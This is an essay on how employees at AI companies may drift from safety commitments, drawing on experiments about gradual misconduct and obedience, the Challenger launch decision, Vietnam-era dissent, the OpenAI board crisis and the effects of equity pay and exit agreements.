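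The two sets of results may be compatible. In the gradual version of the auction game, players had to choose bribery twice in quick succession. Köbis suggested, in comments quoted by PsyPost, that people may be "reluctant to engage in corruption repeatedly" and prefer to get the benefit in a single act. The first step was also plainly a bribe. When a commitment erodes at work, the steps may be months apart, and the first one may not look wrong. Ruth's minor update is closer to the small, easily excused misdeeds in the study by Welsh and colleagues. Nobody knows whether the length of time or the kind of misdeed accounts for the difference, because no single experiment has varied both.

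It would therefore be unwise to assume that serious wrongdoing always starts small. Codreanu (2026) says in *Ethical Fading as Systemic Vulnerability* that ethical failures in complex organisations rarely begin with single deliberate acts, but the auction game shows that some people will take the advantage a large bribe buys without first taking smaller ones. After a minor lapse, some people go on to worse ones and others try to make up for it, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Crimes and misdemeanors*. Guilt doesn't reliably improve behaviour either. *Emotional and Subsequent Behavioral Responses After Unethical Pro-Organizational Behavior*, a review of research on employees who had done wrong on their employer's behalf, cites a study in which those who felt guiltier went on to behave worse at work.

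People can also stop partway. Bocchiaro and Zimbardo (2010), in *Defying Unjust Authority*, ordered participants to make 15 increasingly hostile comments to someone who was failing at a task. Only 30% obeyed to the end. The comments became more hostile in fairly large steps, and participants could easily picture the person receiving them. An AI researcher who agrees to a slightly shorter round of testing has neither warning.

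Welsh and Köbis measured what people did, so their work doesn't show whether people noticed any change in themselves. Gino and Bazerman (2009) seemed to provide part of the answer, reporting that people more readily accept someone else's misconduct when it worsens gradually, and aren't fully aware of doing so. That result is no longer reliable. In February 2025, Max Bazerman wrote that a direct replication had failed and that he no longer stood by the paper. His statement appeared on Many Co-Authors, a website where Francesca Gino's collaborators record what they know about their joint data. Gino had helped to collect the data for all four studies, and Bazerman had never had the raw data.

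Harvard's case against Gino concerned four other papers, which appeared between 2012 and 2020. The university found falsified data in her research and revoked her tenure in May 2025 (Carapezza, 2025, *In extremely rare move, Harvard revokes tenure and cuts ties*). Gino denies misconduct. In November 2026 a judge rejected all eight of her claims against Harvard without ruling on whether she had committed misconduct (Chavez, 2026, *Federal Judge Dismisses Former HBS Professor Francesca Gino’s Claims, Averting Trial*). She has asked him to reconsider one claim (Chavez and Devine Guzmán, 2026, *Former HBS Professor Francesca Gino Asks Court to Reconsider Ruling*).

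### People expect to object and mostly don't

Ruth tells herself that she would notice a real breach and speak up. *To defy or not to defy* (Bocchiaro, Zimbardo and Van Lange, 2012) tested how accurate such predictions are. At VU University in Amsterdam, an experimenter told students about a study in which he had kept people in complete isolation. They had panicked, some had hallucinated, and he had refused to stop when two of them asked. He now wanted to repeat it on students, and he asked each participant to write an enthusiastic message persuading their friends to take part, without mentioning the ill effects. He then left each one alone for seven minutes in a room with a computer, a mailbox and forms for reporting him to a research committee.

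The isolation study was fictitious. The researchers also described the whole situation to a separate group of students and asked what they would do and what an average student would do.

| | Obey | Refuse | Report the experimenter |
|---|---|---|---|
| What 138 students predicted for themselves | 3.6% | 31.9% | 64.5% |
| What they predicted for an average student | 18.8% | 43.9% | 37.3% |
| What 149 other students did | 76.5% | 14.1% | 9.4% |

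Nine of the 14 students who reported the experimenter had written his message first. Personality tests didn't distinguish those who obeyed from those who refused or reported him, though the last two groups were so small that the tests could have missed a difference. Some of those who obeyed used one of Bandura's excuses. One said, "I cooperated because the experimenter asked me to."

This experiment didn't directly test gradual change, because the request came all at once. But it does suggest that Ruth shouldn't count on feeling alarmed when the time comes. If most people misjudge how they would respond to a blatant request from a stranger, they are unlikely to be better at predicting their response to a subtle one from colleagues they like.

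The gap may be smaller than the figures imply. Bocchiaro and Zimbardo ran a similar experiment with 600 students in Palermo, in which 21% refused and 86% of another group predicted that they would refuse. In *On the dynamics of disobedience* (2017), they point out that asking "What would you do?" may itself hint that something is wrong, and that students who obeyed may have thought they were helping a kind man with his work. The Amsterdam students also knew that a committee was still deciding whether to approve the isolation study, and may have left the matter to it. Employees of an AI company with a safety team can reason the same way, often rightly.

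The Palermo experiment also contains some evidence that habits can work in a person's favour. One group first met a professor who asked them to testify falsely against a colleague. Nearly all refused, and 42% of those who refused also declined to write the message, twice the usual share. This figure excludes the five students who agreed to testify, but they were too few to explain the difference. Objecting once, even to something minor, seems to make people more willing to object again.

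### Challenger

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing all seven people on board. Hot gas had escaped through a rocket booster joint that two rubber O-rings should have sealed. The sociologist Diane Vaughan studied the records for her book *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996) and found that NASA and Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, had known about damaged O-rings for more than four years before the launch.

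The designers of the space shuttle's booster joints hadn't expected hot gas to damage the rubber rings that sealed them. After the second shuttle flight, in November 1981, engineers found that gas had eroded one of the rings. They calculated that the ring would have sealed the joint even with much more erosion, and cleared the next flight. Later flights brought further damage, and each time the engineers found an explanation and the shuttle flew again. The sociologist Diane Vaughan called this the normalisation of deviance. In her view, the people involved mostly followed NASA's rules, and each decision seemed reasonable to them given the previous one.

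Roger Boisjoly, a Thiokol engineer who worked on the seals, became alarmed after a shuttle launched in January 1985 with its joints at about 53°F (12°C). He found blackened grease afterwards, a sign that hot gas had blown past a seal. Cold rubber is stiffer and slower to close a gap. In July he warned his managers in a memo that the problem could lead to a catastrophe and kill people. Thiokol set up a team to work on the seals, but he complained that it had too little support.

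On the evening of 27 January 1986, forecasters expected temperatures well below freezing at the launch site. In a teleconference with NASA, Thiokol's engineers recommended waiting until the joints were at 53°F or warmer, and the company's managers backed them. NASA's managers attacked the recommendation, saying the data didn't support it. Thiokol asked for a break, during which Boisjoly and his colleague Arnie Thompson argued again for a delay. A senior manager, Jerald Mason, then told Robert Lund, the vice-president for engineering, to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Lund changed his position, and four managers agreed to recommend the launch. The engineers had no vote.

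Mason was asking Lund to treat the same question as a different kind of question, almost exactly as Tenbrunsel and Messick describe. The burden of proof had also moved. Lund later told the presidential commission investigating the disaster that Thiokol normally had to prove a launch was safe, but had found itself having to prove this one was unsafe.

NASA's managers had reason to question the data, because the engineers had looked mainly at flights with damage. Some of those flights had been warm, so temperature seemed to matter little. When the commission included the undamaged flights, it found that 3 of the 20 flights with joints at 66°F or above had shown damage, compared with all four of the colder flights.

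The Challenger disaster fits both sides of the argument about small steps. NASA and Thiokol had come to accept O-ring damage over four years, but Thiokol's managers reversed their recommendation in about half an hour. The long habit probably made the quick reversal easier. Everyone had already agreed that the shuttle could fly with damaged rings, so Boisjoly couldn't point to an established limit that this launch would break. The engineers who objected noticed the danger late, after they had helped write the earlier analyses that supplied arguments against their position.

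Boisjoly gave the commission his memos and testified about the teleconference. Thiokol then shut him out of the work on a new joint, and some of his colleagues and neighbours shunned him. Doctors diagnosed him with post-traumatic stress, and he went on sick leave and never returned to the company. In 1988 the American Association for the Advancement of Science gave him an award for scientific freedom and responsibility, and he spent much of his later life lecturing on engineering ethics.

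### How much of this applies to AI companies?

The percentages from the student experiments almost certainly don't carry over. The students dealt with strangers for less than an hour, in return for a few euros or course credit. Staff at an AI lab have years to think, know their subject well, and often work with people who talk about catastrophe over lunch. It may be harder for a moral question to fade there. But people can talk about safety every day and still come to treat it as a set of forms to complete before a launch. Finding out would require following the commitments of AI employees over several years, which nobody seems to have done.

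The finding that people overrate their willingness to object is more likely to carry over, since it appeared in two countries and has a long history in obedience research. An AI researcher who feels sure she would resign over a serious breach should therefore be less confident that she would.

The Challenger case resembles work at an AI company more closely than a laboratory experiment does, because it involved experts, deadlines and a customer. Each safe return seemed to confirm that the damage was acceptable, but it was weak evidence about a launch colder than any before it. Similarly, an AI company that releases several models without serious harm may conclude that its testing is adequate, and then apply the same testing to a model more capable than any of them. AI researchers are worse off than Boisjoly in one way, because they often disagree about what a warning sign would look like,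 whereas he could examine a damaged ring.

But Challenger is famous because it ended in disaster. Engineers accept small anomalies all the time, mostly without harm, and a study that starts from a catastrophe will make every earlier compromise look like a step towards it. NASA lost a second shuttle, Columbia, in 2003, after years of accepting damage from falling foam, so the pattern wasn't limited to O-rings. But two disasters can't show how often accepting small problems leads to a large one.

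Anthropic's decision to extend its testing deadline after missing it looks a little like NASA's early decisions about O-rings. Anthropic published the change and its reasons, so nobody had to rely on memory to notice it. But NASA also kept records, and its reviewers approved later flights after engineers presented the O-ring damage at formal reviews.

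## How do loyalty and the wish for influence silence people?

Some people see a problem clearly but say little about it. They may be saving their influence for a more important argument, or they may not want to let down colleagues they like. James Thomson saw both happen in the American government during the Vietnam War, when he worked on East Asia at the State Department and the White House from 1961 to 1966. In *How Could Vietnam Happen?*, Thomson (1968) tried to explain how able people with high ideals had produced a policy he thought disastrous.

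### The effectiveness trap

According to Thomson, an official's most important asset was his "effectiveness", a mysterious mixture of training, style and connections. The worst thing a colleague could whisper about him was "I'm afraid Charlie's beginning to lose his effectiveness." To stay effective, an official had to choose his fights, so he gave way on one issue hoping that people would listen to him on a later one. Thomson called this the effectiveness trap. It also discouraged officials from resigning in protest, because anyone who left gave up even a small chance of preventing something bad. Thomson saw the same behaviour in rich and famous men whose place in history was secure, so career worries can't be the whole explanation.

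Each decision to stay quiet can be reasonable. Suppose Ruth has doubts about a series of releases, each twice as risky as the one before. Her first objection has a 30% chance of stopping a release. After that, her colleagues think of her as difficult, and each later objection has only a 10% chance. Before each release, she compares objecting both now and next time with staying quiet now and objecting next time. The figures are invented, and the last two columns give the harm she can expect to prevent over the two releases.

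| Release | Harm at stake | Object now and next time | Stay quiet now, object next time |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| Second | 2 | 1.0 | 1.2 |
| Third | 4 | 2.0 | 2.4 |
| Fourth | 8 | 4.0 | 4.8 |

The same reasoning leads Ruth to stay quiet at every release, so she prevents no harm. If she had objected to all four releases, she could have expected to prevent 1.7 units of harm. Saving her one good objection for the fourth would have raised that to 2.4 units, but only if she had known that the fourth was the right one to object to. Her mistake is to plan one step ahead in a series with no obvious end. At an AI lab, the next model is usually more capable than the last, so there is nearly always a more important argument to wait for.

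The example probably makes waiting look better than it is, because it assumes that people keep the influence they don't use. Colleagues who have watched Ruth agree to three releases will expect her to agree to the fourth, and she will find it harder to object. Thomson wrote that people who take part in a decision gain a stake in it, and that changing their minds later means rejecting a whole chain of earlier decisions. He was describing the architects of the war, but someone who had doubts and still voted with them has much the same problem.

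Hope also makes it easier to wait. In January 1965 Thomson took one of the administration's most senior officials aside at a dinner and told him he was worried about plans to bomb North Vietnam. The official told him not to worry, because a neutral government would come to power in Saigon and politely ask the Americans to leave before any such plan took effect. After the bombing began, Thomson and others kept going through 1965 and 1966 because they believed peace talks would begin within six months.

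The best moment to use influence had already passed by then. In the summer of 1964 President Johnson told his chief advisers to lay out every option for Vietnam so he could consider them after the election. They gave him one serious option, bombing the North, and two that nobody could have chosen, which Thomson summarised as blowing up the world and running away. Thomson doesn't say how many of the advisers had private doubts. But Johnson had asked for alternatives and received unanimous advice, and anyone who had been holding back an objection for an important occasion should have raised it then.

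Choosing one's fights is still sensible. If a researcher objects to every release with equal force, her colleagues can't tell which objections matter, and they will soon stop trying. But choosing one's fights becomes a trap when she can't say what she is saving her influence for. In one version of Ruth's story, she voted for a release in return for something definite, outside testing of the next model, while the official in the effectiveness trap gets only the hope that people will listen to him later.

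### The in-house dissenter

Some officials objected repeatedly and kept their jobs. When George Ball, the second-ranking official at the State Department, began to express doubts about the war, his colleagues warmly encouraged him to become the in-house devil's advocate. Whenever they considered escalating, they asked him to speak, and then they escalated. Thomson assumed that Ball felt good because he had fought for what was right, and that the others felt good because they had given the case against escalation a full hearing. Johnson is said to have greeted another doubter, his aide Bill Moyers, with "Well, here comes Mr. Stop-the-Bombing". Thomson admitted that being called his boss's "favorite dove" gave him a considerable sense of dignity and acceptance.

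He called the process the domestication of dissenters. It satisfied the dissenter's wish to stay and eased everyone else's conscience. It also made the dissenter's objections predictable. If Ball opposed every escalation, his colleagues couldn't tell from his opposition whether this one was worse than the last, and they could discount what he said before he said it.

The government then put its doubters to work defending the war, because they were good at talking to critics. One of Thomson's senior colleagues, who had dealt with the region since 1954, spent three quarters of his working days on public relations, drafting replies to prominent critics and meeting delegations of Quakers and academics. Thomson had to prepare a White House pamphlet called *Why Vietnam* and fought unsuccessfully to add a question mark to its title.

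An AI lab could turn its safety researchers into token dissenters without anyone intending it. The researcher who always raises the risk of misuse might get a regular slot in the launch meeting and the respect of her colleagues. When journalists ask whether the company takes safety seriously, the press office might send her to talk to them. But if her objections never delay or change a launch, or even oblige someone to answer them in writing, the company is getting more from her dissent than she is.

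Thomson admitted that things might have become worse faster if Ball had kept silent or left before 1966. Nobody can check this, but the possibility is a real difficulty for his argument, because a dissenter who slows a bad policy has achieved something even if he never wins. Thomson was also a participant who disliked the policy, and he was guessing at what Ball and the others felt. But he had little reason to invent the unflattering story about himself, which shows most clearly how pleasant domestication can be.

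### The wish to belong

Thomson's officials wanted influence for the good they could do with it, or at least thought they did. C. S. Lewis, the literary scholar and novelist, was more interested in people who simply want to be on the inside. *The Inner Ring* (Lewis, 1944), a lecture to students at King's College London, describes two hierarchies that exist in any school, hospital or business. One is official, and anyone can look it up. The other has no membership list or admissions procedure, but has signs such as shared slang and nicknames. People gradually find out that it exists and that they are outside it, and later, perhaps, that they have got in.

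Lewis thought the wish to get into such a circle was one of the strongest motives in most people's lives. He predicted that for nine in ten of his listeners, the choice that could turn them into scoundrels would look undramatic, with no threats or bribes. Someone they had recently got to know, and hoped to know better, would mention over a drink or coffee, between two jokes, something that "we always do", though outsiders make a fuss about it. They would go along because they couldn't bear to see the friendly face turn cold, and the next thing would be a little further from the rules.

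He didn't think inner rings were bad in themselves. Colleagues have to discuss some things in confidence, and it is good when they become friends. He objected to the longing to be inside one, partly because getting in never satisfies it. The circle loses its charm once it has admitted you, and you start looking for another. He recommended caring about the work instead. People who do that become "sound craftsmen", and other good craftsmen recognise them, whether or not they belong to the group that runs things.

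Lewis was giving a moralist's lecture, and his only evidence was an appeal to what his listeners would recognise in themselves. But his description fits AI labs uncomfortably well. A small number of people know what the next model can do, they can't tell anyone outside, and many of them believe it will change history. Ruth may sincerely think she keeps her seat on the committee because she can do good there. She may also dread having to learn about the next model from the newspaper, like everyone else. Either motive would lead her to keep quiet, so she can't easily tell which one did.

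Some employees have noticed the pull in themselves. Carlsmith (2025), *leaving open philanthropy going to anthropic*, explains why the philosopher Joe Carlsmith was taking a job at Anthropic. In the discussion below it, an Anthropic employee listed several sources of bias, including their social environment, a stable and prestigious job, a reluctance to hurt people's feelings, and "inner ring dynamics of being in the know about things". The employee thought that together these mattered far more than their company shares, which other commenters doubted. One commenter recalled an argument that having all your friends and colleagues believe something probably distorts your judgement more than owning shares does. That commenter thought it might well be true, and concluded that people should refuse the shares and also plan for how to deal with their friends' influence. The commenter added that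 pessimists about AI have the same problem, which is fair, since they also tend to spend their time with people who agree with them.

Shaya Zarkesh, a researcher who left Anthropic in about September 2026, called its culture a "hive mind" while he still worked there, according to IT之家's *Anthropic 离职研究员：阿莫迪和奥尔特曼不妨坐下来好好谈谈*, a Chinese report on his open letter to former colleagues. But he says he didn't see at the time that the company's distrust of its competitors might be turning its most important partners into enemies. He recognized the conformity but still shared one of the beliefs it produced. After leaving, he talked to hundreds of people in AI and the media and became more confident that he had been right to leave. He now urges his former colleagues to get out and talk to others in the industry. His new contacts may have influenced him too, but belonging to two groups at least lets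 a person compare their views.

### Ivan Vendrov and the arguments he couldn't win

A person can also fall silent because she keeps losing the argument. Ivan Vendrov worked in a junior role at Anthropic when it had about forty employees. His *Some Memories of Early Anthropic* (2026) describes the period from October 2022 to May 2023. He had been unsure about joining, and writes that in retrospect he decided when one of the founders told him that serious people in Washington were watching AI closely, adding, "I speak to them regularly. They trust me." This is the kind of attraction Lewis described.

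By November he had lost much of his motivation. He had expected to help decide how the company's AI should benefit the world, but found that others had mostly decided already. The company would automate tasks such as customer support and use the revenue to raise money for bigger models and more research. He also doubted that the company's safety method, training assistants to be helpful, honest and harmless, would work for much more powerful systems. But his colleagues were brilliant, the leaders responded well to criticism, and he knew he was too fond of his own grand theories, so, he writes, "I swallow my doubts."

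In December a friend told him that he was obviously unhappy. His gut feeling was that "we're not doing what matters", but he thought, "I can't win any of the arguments". He decided he needed to work harder and find better arguments. When he told his manager that he wasn't getting to work on projects he believed in, the manager advised him to work longer hours to fit them in. One night he lay awake thinking that AI companies were creating a billion "traumatized bureaucrats", and wrote in his journal, "I don't know why this is bad but it is." NDTV reports that he also wrote in his journal that he did not feel safe at the company, and that he resigned in April 2023.

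Vendrov cautions that he took few notes at the time, so he gives the gist of conversations from memory, and that he has changed some personal details. He chose emotionally intense moments, partly because they are easier to remember and partly because sharing them doesn't violate the spirit of his confidentiality agreements. He says the essay doesn't describe "what Anthropic is like", and that he has little idea what has happened there since. He had also arrived somewhat burned out from running a startup, just after a long relationship had ended, and either might explain some of his unhappiness.

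He raised his doubts, so he doesn't seem to have been saving his influence. When he lost, he took the losses as a sign that he hadn't thought hard enough. The leaders' openness to criticism may have made this worse, since it is harder to keep believing something is wrong when intelligent people have listened patiently and explained why it isn't.

Whether he should have changed his mind depends on how likely he was to lose the argument even if he was right. Suppose a new employee thinks there is an even chance that her doubt is justified. Her colleagues argue so well that she would lose 95% of the time if she were wrong and 80% of the time if she were right. Losing should lower her confidence from 50% to about 46%. If she would lose only 30% of the time when right, losing should lower it to 24%. Losing to the same people again adds little evidence in the first case, because their skill explains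 all the defeats.

A doubter inside a company is likely to lose an argument even when she is right, for several reasons. She is having the argument for the first time, with colleagues who have had it many times. They outnumber her and may know things about the technology that she doesn't. People who weren't persuaded by the company's case have mostly left or never joined, so she rarely has an ally. She may also have accepted the burden of proof without noticing, as Thiokol's engineers did the night before the Challenger launch.

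An employee who loses an argument about her doubts should take the loss more seriously if the other person answered her actual reason for doubt, and if the answer still convinces her a week later when she explains it to a friend outside the company. A new fact should change her mind more than a clever reply. She can also imagine arguing with an equally able person from an organisation that wants to halt AI development. If she would lose that argument too, losing the first one mostly shows that she is easy to out-argue, and she should go back to the evidence.

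A gut feeling doesn't deserve much trust on its own either. An experienced nurse may sense that a patient is getting worse before she can say why, but she has seen many patients and soon learned what happened to each. Nobody has that kind of experience with AI far more capable than people. Vendrov's doubt about the safety research deserved more weight than his feeling about bureaucrats, because he could have spelled out what he expected to fail and someone could have tested it. Nothing in his essay shows that he was right. But he didn't need to prove it to decide that he no longer wanted to do the work, as long as he didn't treat that decision as proof that his colleagues were wrong.

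### What technology workers tell researchers

Interview studies suggest that speaking up often fails for more practical reasons. For *It's about power* (2023), David Gray Widder and colleagues surveyed 115 people who worked on software and interviewed 21, across five continents. Participants' concerns ranged from simple bugs to whether their whole industry ought to exist, and included military work, surveillance and advertising. Most could identify a problem without help, but had more trouble getting it addressed, because they couldn't risk their jobs or immigration status, or because their organisation rewarded other things. Even fairly senior engineers often lacked the power to resolve their concerns.

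Sanna Ali and colleagues, in *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (2023), interviewed 25 technology workers, most of whom were employed to bring ethics into AI product development. These workers had official permission to object, so they resemble Ball more than Vendrov. They struggled to get attention in companies organised around launching products, and they couldn't easily express their results in the metrics managers used to set goals. Frequent reorganisations also broke up the relationships they depended on. All this made it personally risky to raise problems, especially for people from marginalised groups.

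People who save up influence can lose it in a reorganisation. Ruth may spend two years earning a research director's trust, then lose her standing when he moves to another division.

Both samples are small, and people with a grievance may be more willing to talk to a researcher about ethics at work. Most participants didn't work at frontier AI companies, where staff are better paid and more joined because of AI's risks. The studies can show how people fall silent but not how many do. They also make Thomson's and Lewis's explanations look a little too psychological, since some employees keep quiet simply to protect their visas.

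### The letter from OpenAI's staff

Loyalty can also lead people at an AI company to speak out forcefully. On Friday 17 November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive, saying, without giving examples, that he had not been "consistently candid" with it. The board belonged to the charity that controlled the company, and its duty was to the charity's mission of making advanced AI benefit humanity. By Monday more than 500 of about 770 employees had signed a letter to the directors, and the number soon passed 700. They wrote that they might leave for Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, and would do so imminently unless the board resigned and reinstated Altman. Microsoft had offered jobs to all of them. An agreement for his return followed late on Tuesday, and most of the directors who had removed him left.

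Many signatures were surely sincere. Altman was popular, and the board had dismissed him without warning or an explanation that staff could assess. According to the letter, the directors had told the company's leaders that allowing OpenAI to be destroyed "would be consistent with the mission". This could have been true, since the charity's duty was to humanity, not the company, but it was bound to alarm people who had spent years building the company. An employee could think the board had behaved recklessly without having a view on Altman's honesty.

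There is also evidence of group pressure. Business Insider reported in December 2023 that some employees had felt pressure from colleagues to sign the letter, and that few of them wanted to work at Microsoft. Helen Toner, one of the directors who had removed Altman, said in a 2024 interview that staff had heard they had only two choices, to take him back at once or watch the company collapse, and that people were afraid of crossing him. Toner had lost the fight and had reason to explain the letter this way, but her account fits the high share of staff who signed. Once nine in ten of your colleagues have signed a public list, leaving your name off shows open disagreement with people you have to go on working with.

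Staff also had a financial reason to sign. OpenAI had been arranging for employees to sell shares at a price that valued the company at about $86 billion, and the sale was unlikely to go ahead if the company collapsed.

We can't tell from the letter alone how much each motive mattered, because any of the three could have led nearly everyone to sign, and one person could easily have had all of them. The order of the signatures is slightly more informative. Pressure from a near-unanimous list can't explain the first few hundred signatures, because there was no such list yet, though a call from a respected colleague might. Pressure from the list explains the last hundred much better. A secret ballot would have helped to separate conviction from pressure, and comparing employees who had shares to sell with those who had none might have shown the effect of money, but nobody seems to have published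 either.

Ilya Sutskever's signature shows how little signing the letter revealed about a person's view of Altman. As a director, he had voted to remove Altman on the Friday. On the Monday he said publicly that he deeply regretted his part in it, and he signed the letter. He may have changed his mind about Altman, or he may still have distrusted him and wanted to save the company. Other employees with doubts about Altman could use the letter to say that they wanted OpenAI to survive, but not to add that the board might have had a point.

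## How does equity pay affect judgement and speech?

The employees who signed the letter to OpenAI's board received much of their pay as shares. Start-ups often pay this way because they are short of cash and want people to stay. Some employees at OpenAI and Anthropic now hold shares worth more than they could earn in salary over a lifetime. These holdings affect when people leave and what they say afterwards, and may also affect what they believe.

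### How employees come to own shares

In a share grant, a company promises an employee shares, or options to buy shares at a fixed price. These vest, meaning they become hers, commonly over four years. Many grants have a "cliff", a date before which nothing vests. With a one-year cliff, an employee who leaves after 11 months gets nothing, while one who leaves after 12 keeps a quarter of the grant (SmartAsset, *OpenAI Employee Stock Compensation*, 2026). Anthropic's chief financial officer, Krishna Rao, has 14 million options on this schedule. A quarter vested after a year, and the rest vest monthly over the next three years (Financial Express, *Anthropic IPO*, 2026).

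Staff at a private company can't easily turn their shares into cash, because there is no public market for them. Companies therefore organise occasional sales, called tender offers, in which they or their investors buy shares from staff on terms the company sets. In 2025 Anthropic let people with at least two years' service sell up to 20% of their shares, with a limit of $2 million each, according to The Decoder's *Some Anthropic staffers are poised to become millionaires this month*. In a far larger sale that October, more than 600 current and former OpenAI employees sold $6.6 billion of shares, and about 75 of them reached the limit of $30 million (The Decoder's *OpenAI's internal share sale minted roughly 75 multimillionaires*, 2026). In August 2026 OpenAI completed another sale of about $7 billion, at a price that valued the company at $852 billion (Insider.gr's *Η OpenAI ολοκλήρωσε την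 πώληση μετοχών ύψους 7 δισ. ενόψει ενδεχόμενης IPO*, citing CNBC).

After a public listing, anyone can trade the company's shares, but insiders usually agree not to sell theirs for a period called a "lock-up". Anthropic listed on 19 November 2026 at $83 a share, which valued it at around $1.5 trillion. The price touched $115 that day and closed 17.1% above the issue price, according to Gulf News' *Anthropic falls up to 7% as insider selling fears grow*. Staff other than the founders could sell 10% of their shares immediately and can sell another 35% after the company reports its annual results. The founders must hold most of theirs for a year.

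OpenAI has postponed its IPO until the first half of 2027. In September it wanted to raise $30 billion at a valuation of $1.4 trillion or more, but investors were less interested than it had hoped, and it is now trying to raise up to $20 billion at $1.25 trillion, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (2026). It had raised about $11 billion by early December, according to Radar Digital's *OpenAI struggles to raise US$ 20 billion and postpones IPO* (2026).

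At the end of September, holders of Anthropic options had paper gains of $119 billion, of which $73 billion had vested. That averages roughly $22 million for each of the company's approximately 5,300 employees at the time, though former employees hold some of the options and early joiners hold far more than late ones. VCCircle's *Anthropic’s record $81-bn IPO to mint thousands of millionaires* gives two outside estimates, which Reuters couldn't verify. Hill, a marketplace for private shares, estimates that 598 people who aren't founders hold at least $100 million each. Sacra, a research firm, estimates that about 2,800 current and former employees have at least $1 million in vested shares.

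### Always one more payment

Suppose Ruth's company gives her a grant worth $4 million that vests over 48 months, with nothing vesting until 12 months have passed. The table shows what she keeps if she leaves.

| Ruth leaves after | If the share price stays the same | If the share price triples |
|---|---|---|
| 10 months | $0 | $0 |
| 12 months | $1 million | $3 million |
| 24 months | $2 million | $6 million |
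| 48 months | $4 million | $12 million |

In month 10 Ruth decides that the company no longer takes testing seriously and that she ought to leave. If she leaves now she gets no equity, but if she waits two months she gets $1 million, so she waits. After the cliff, she vests about $83,000 of equity each month, or $250,000 if the share price has tripled. If $50,000 is enough for her to put up with another month of the job, she stays for month 13 and faces the same choice in month 14. If she keeps planning to leave after the next vesting date, she can put off leaving 36 times before the grant runs out, and by then the company will probably have given her another.

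She is right to take the money if $50,000 would make up for the discomfort of another month and her staying harms nobody. But she should also ask whether she would spend three years on work she thinks is wrong for $3 million. If she would refuse that but accept each of the 36 monthly offers that add up to it, one of her answers must be wrong. It is probably the monthly one, because it is easy to overlook effects that build up slowly, such as getting used to the work or helping to build a series of more dangerous models.

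A tripling is modest by recent standards. Investors paid the equivalent of $5.61 for an Anthropic share in March 2025, $25.91 in February 2026 and $58.90 in May 2026, according to Protos' *Anthropic was keeping its IPO share price secret* (2026). If Ruth had received her $4 million grant at the March 2025 price, one month's vesting would have been worth about $385,000 by February 2026 and more than $1.2 million at the listing. AI companies become more valuable largely because their models become more capable, which worries many of the people who think about leaving. Ruth is therefore likely to be paid the most for staying when her reasons for leaving are strongest.

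Few people seem to have left Anthropic during this rise. Andrew Benson, who runs Hill, told CNN that turnover had been very low and that the shares had definitely deterred people from leaving, because they knew what they would be giving up (reported in Bulgarian in 24 Chasa, *5100 служители на Anthropic станаха милионери след борсовия дебют на компанията*, 2026). But Benson follows the shares rather than the staff's opinions, and people also stay at successful companies because they like the work or believe in it.

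### Bought silence and sincere bias

Money can keep Ruth quiet in two ways. She may think a model is dangerous but decide not to say so because speaking up would cost her money. Or having $20 million that depends on the company's success may bias how she reads the test results, so that she honestly concludes the model is safe. A law that protects whistleblowers could help her in the first case but not in the second, where she has no warning to give.

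Unvested shares mostly give people a reason to stay. People keep their vested shares after they leave, but they lose money if the price falls. For someone with $10 million in shares, a 1% fall costs $100,000. But one researcher's warning will rarely move the price of a trillion-dollar company by even 1%, so a shareholder who considers only money has less reason to keep quiet than one might expect.

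After the early opportunities to sell, most Anthropic staff must fix the number of shares, the price and the date in advance, and many must then wait 60 days, according to Mint's *Anthropic’s $81 billion IPO creates a massive payday*. An employee under these rules who finds something alarming therefore can't sell and warn the public the next morning, which would probably be insider trading anyway. But the rules are also meant to let executives share sensitive information with staff more freely, and staff who know more about the company are better able to object.

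Experiments on money and judgement suggest that sincere bias is common. *Explaining Bargaining Impasse* (Babcock and Loewenstein, 1997) describes several based on a real Texas lawsuit, in which an injured motorcyclist sued a driver for $100,000. Pairs of students, one playing the motorcyclist and the other the driver, read the same evidence and tried to agree on a settlement. Before negotiating, each student guessed how much a judge had awarded and earned a small bonus if the guess was close. The motorcyclists' guesses averaged about $14,500 higher than the drivers'. The students had no reason to exaggerate, because the bonus rewarded only accuracy and their opponents never saw the guesses.

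In a later version, some students learned which side they were on only after reading the evidence. Only 6% of these pairs of students failed to settle, compared with 28% of the pairs who had known from the start. The students' interests seem to have changed how they read the evidence more than how they weighed it afterwards. Ruth's shares may have affected her reading in the same way, because she owned them before she saw any of her company's safety tests.

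Don Moore, Lloyd Tanlu and Max Bazerman studied something closer to a professional's position in *Conflict of Interest and the Intrusion of Bias* (2010). Participants estimated the value of a fictional company that was up for sale, some as auditors for the buyer and others as auditors for the seller. Their public reports favoured their own clients. When the researchers then paid them for accurate private estimates, those leaned the same way, so the participants apparently believed what they had reported. Bazerman later disowned the paper on gradual misconduct that he wrote with Francesca Gino, but Gino wasn't an author of this one.

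Being on someone's side biased the auditors in that experiment, so taking away an employee's shares wouldn't necessarily make her impartial. This supports the Anthropic employee's view that friends and a prestigious job mattered more than shares. Both experiments involved small sums, so neither shows how bias grows with the amount of money. A few dollars produced some bias, and $20 million might produce much more or hardly any more.

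The direction of any bias is also hard to predict. Holding shares in an AI company doesn't give people a financial reason to believe that AI is harmless, and Anthropic's leaders have become very rich while warning that it could be catastrophic. Equity is more likely to strengthen beliefs such as "we are the careful ones" and "it would be worse if somebody else were ahead", which justify both the work and the share price. But people often joined because they already held these beliefs, which may be true.

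The distribution of wealth at Anthropic would allow a partial test of whether owning shares biases judgement. Benson told Reuters that someone who started early in a very junior job should end up better off than someone who joined in a very senior one just before the listing. If shares do bias judgement, the early junior employee's confidence in the company should have risen more since joining than the late senior employee's. But the early employee has also had longer to absorb colleagues' opinions, so the test would also need to compare people who joined at the same time with grants of different sizes. Nobody seems to have published such a comparison.

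### OpenAI's exit agreements

OpenAI tried to use equity to buy the silence of departing staff. Employees there often received most of their expected pay as equity, and assumed that vested equity was as securely theirs as salary they had already been paid. But from 2019 the company's documents gave it a way to take vested equity back. When employees resigned, OpenAI told them by letter that they had to sign a release within 60 days to keep it. Vox reported that in some cases the release documents expired after seven days.

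The agreement that came with the release forbade departing employees to criticise OpenAI for the rest of their lives. In *ChatGPT can talk, but OpenAI employees sure can't*, published in Vox, Piper (2024) revealed that even acknowledging the agreement's existence would break it, and that anyone who refused to sign, or who signed and later broke the terms, could lose all their vested equity. According to Business Insider, a California employment lawyer told Vox that threatening to take back vested equity was "egregious and unusual".

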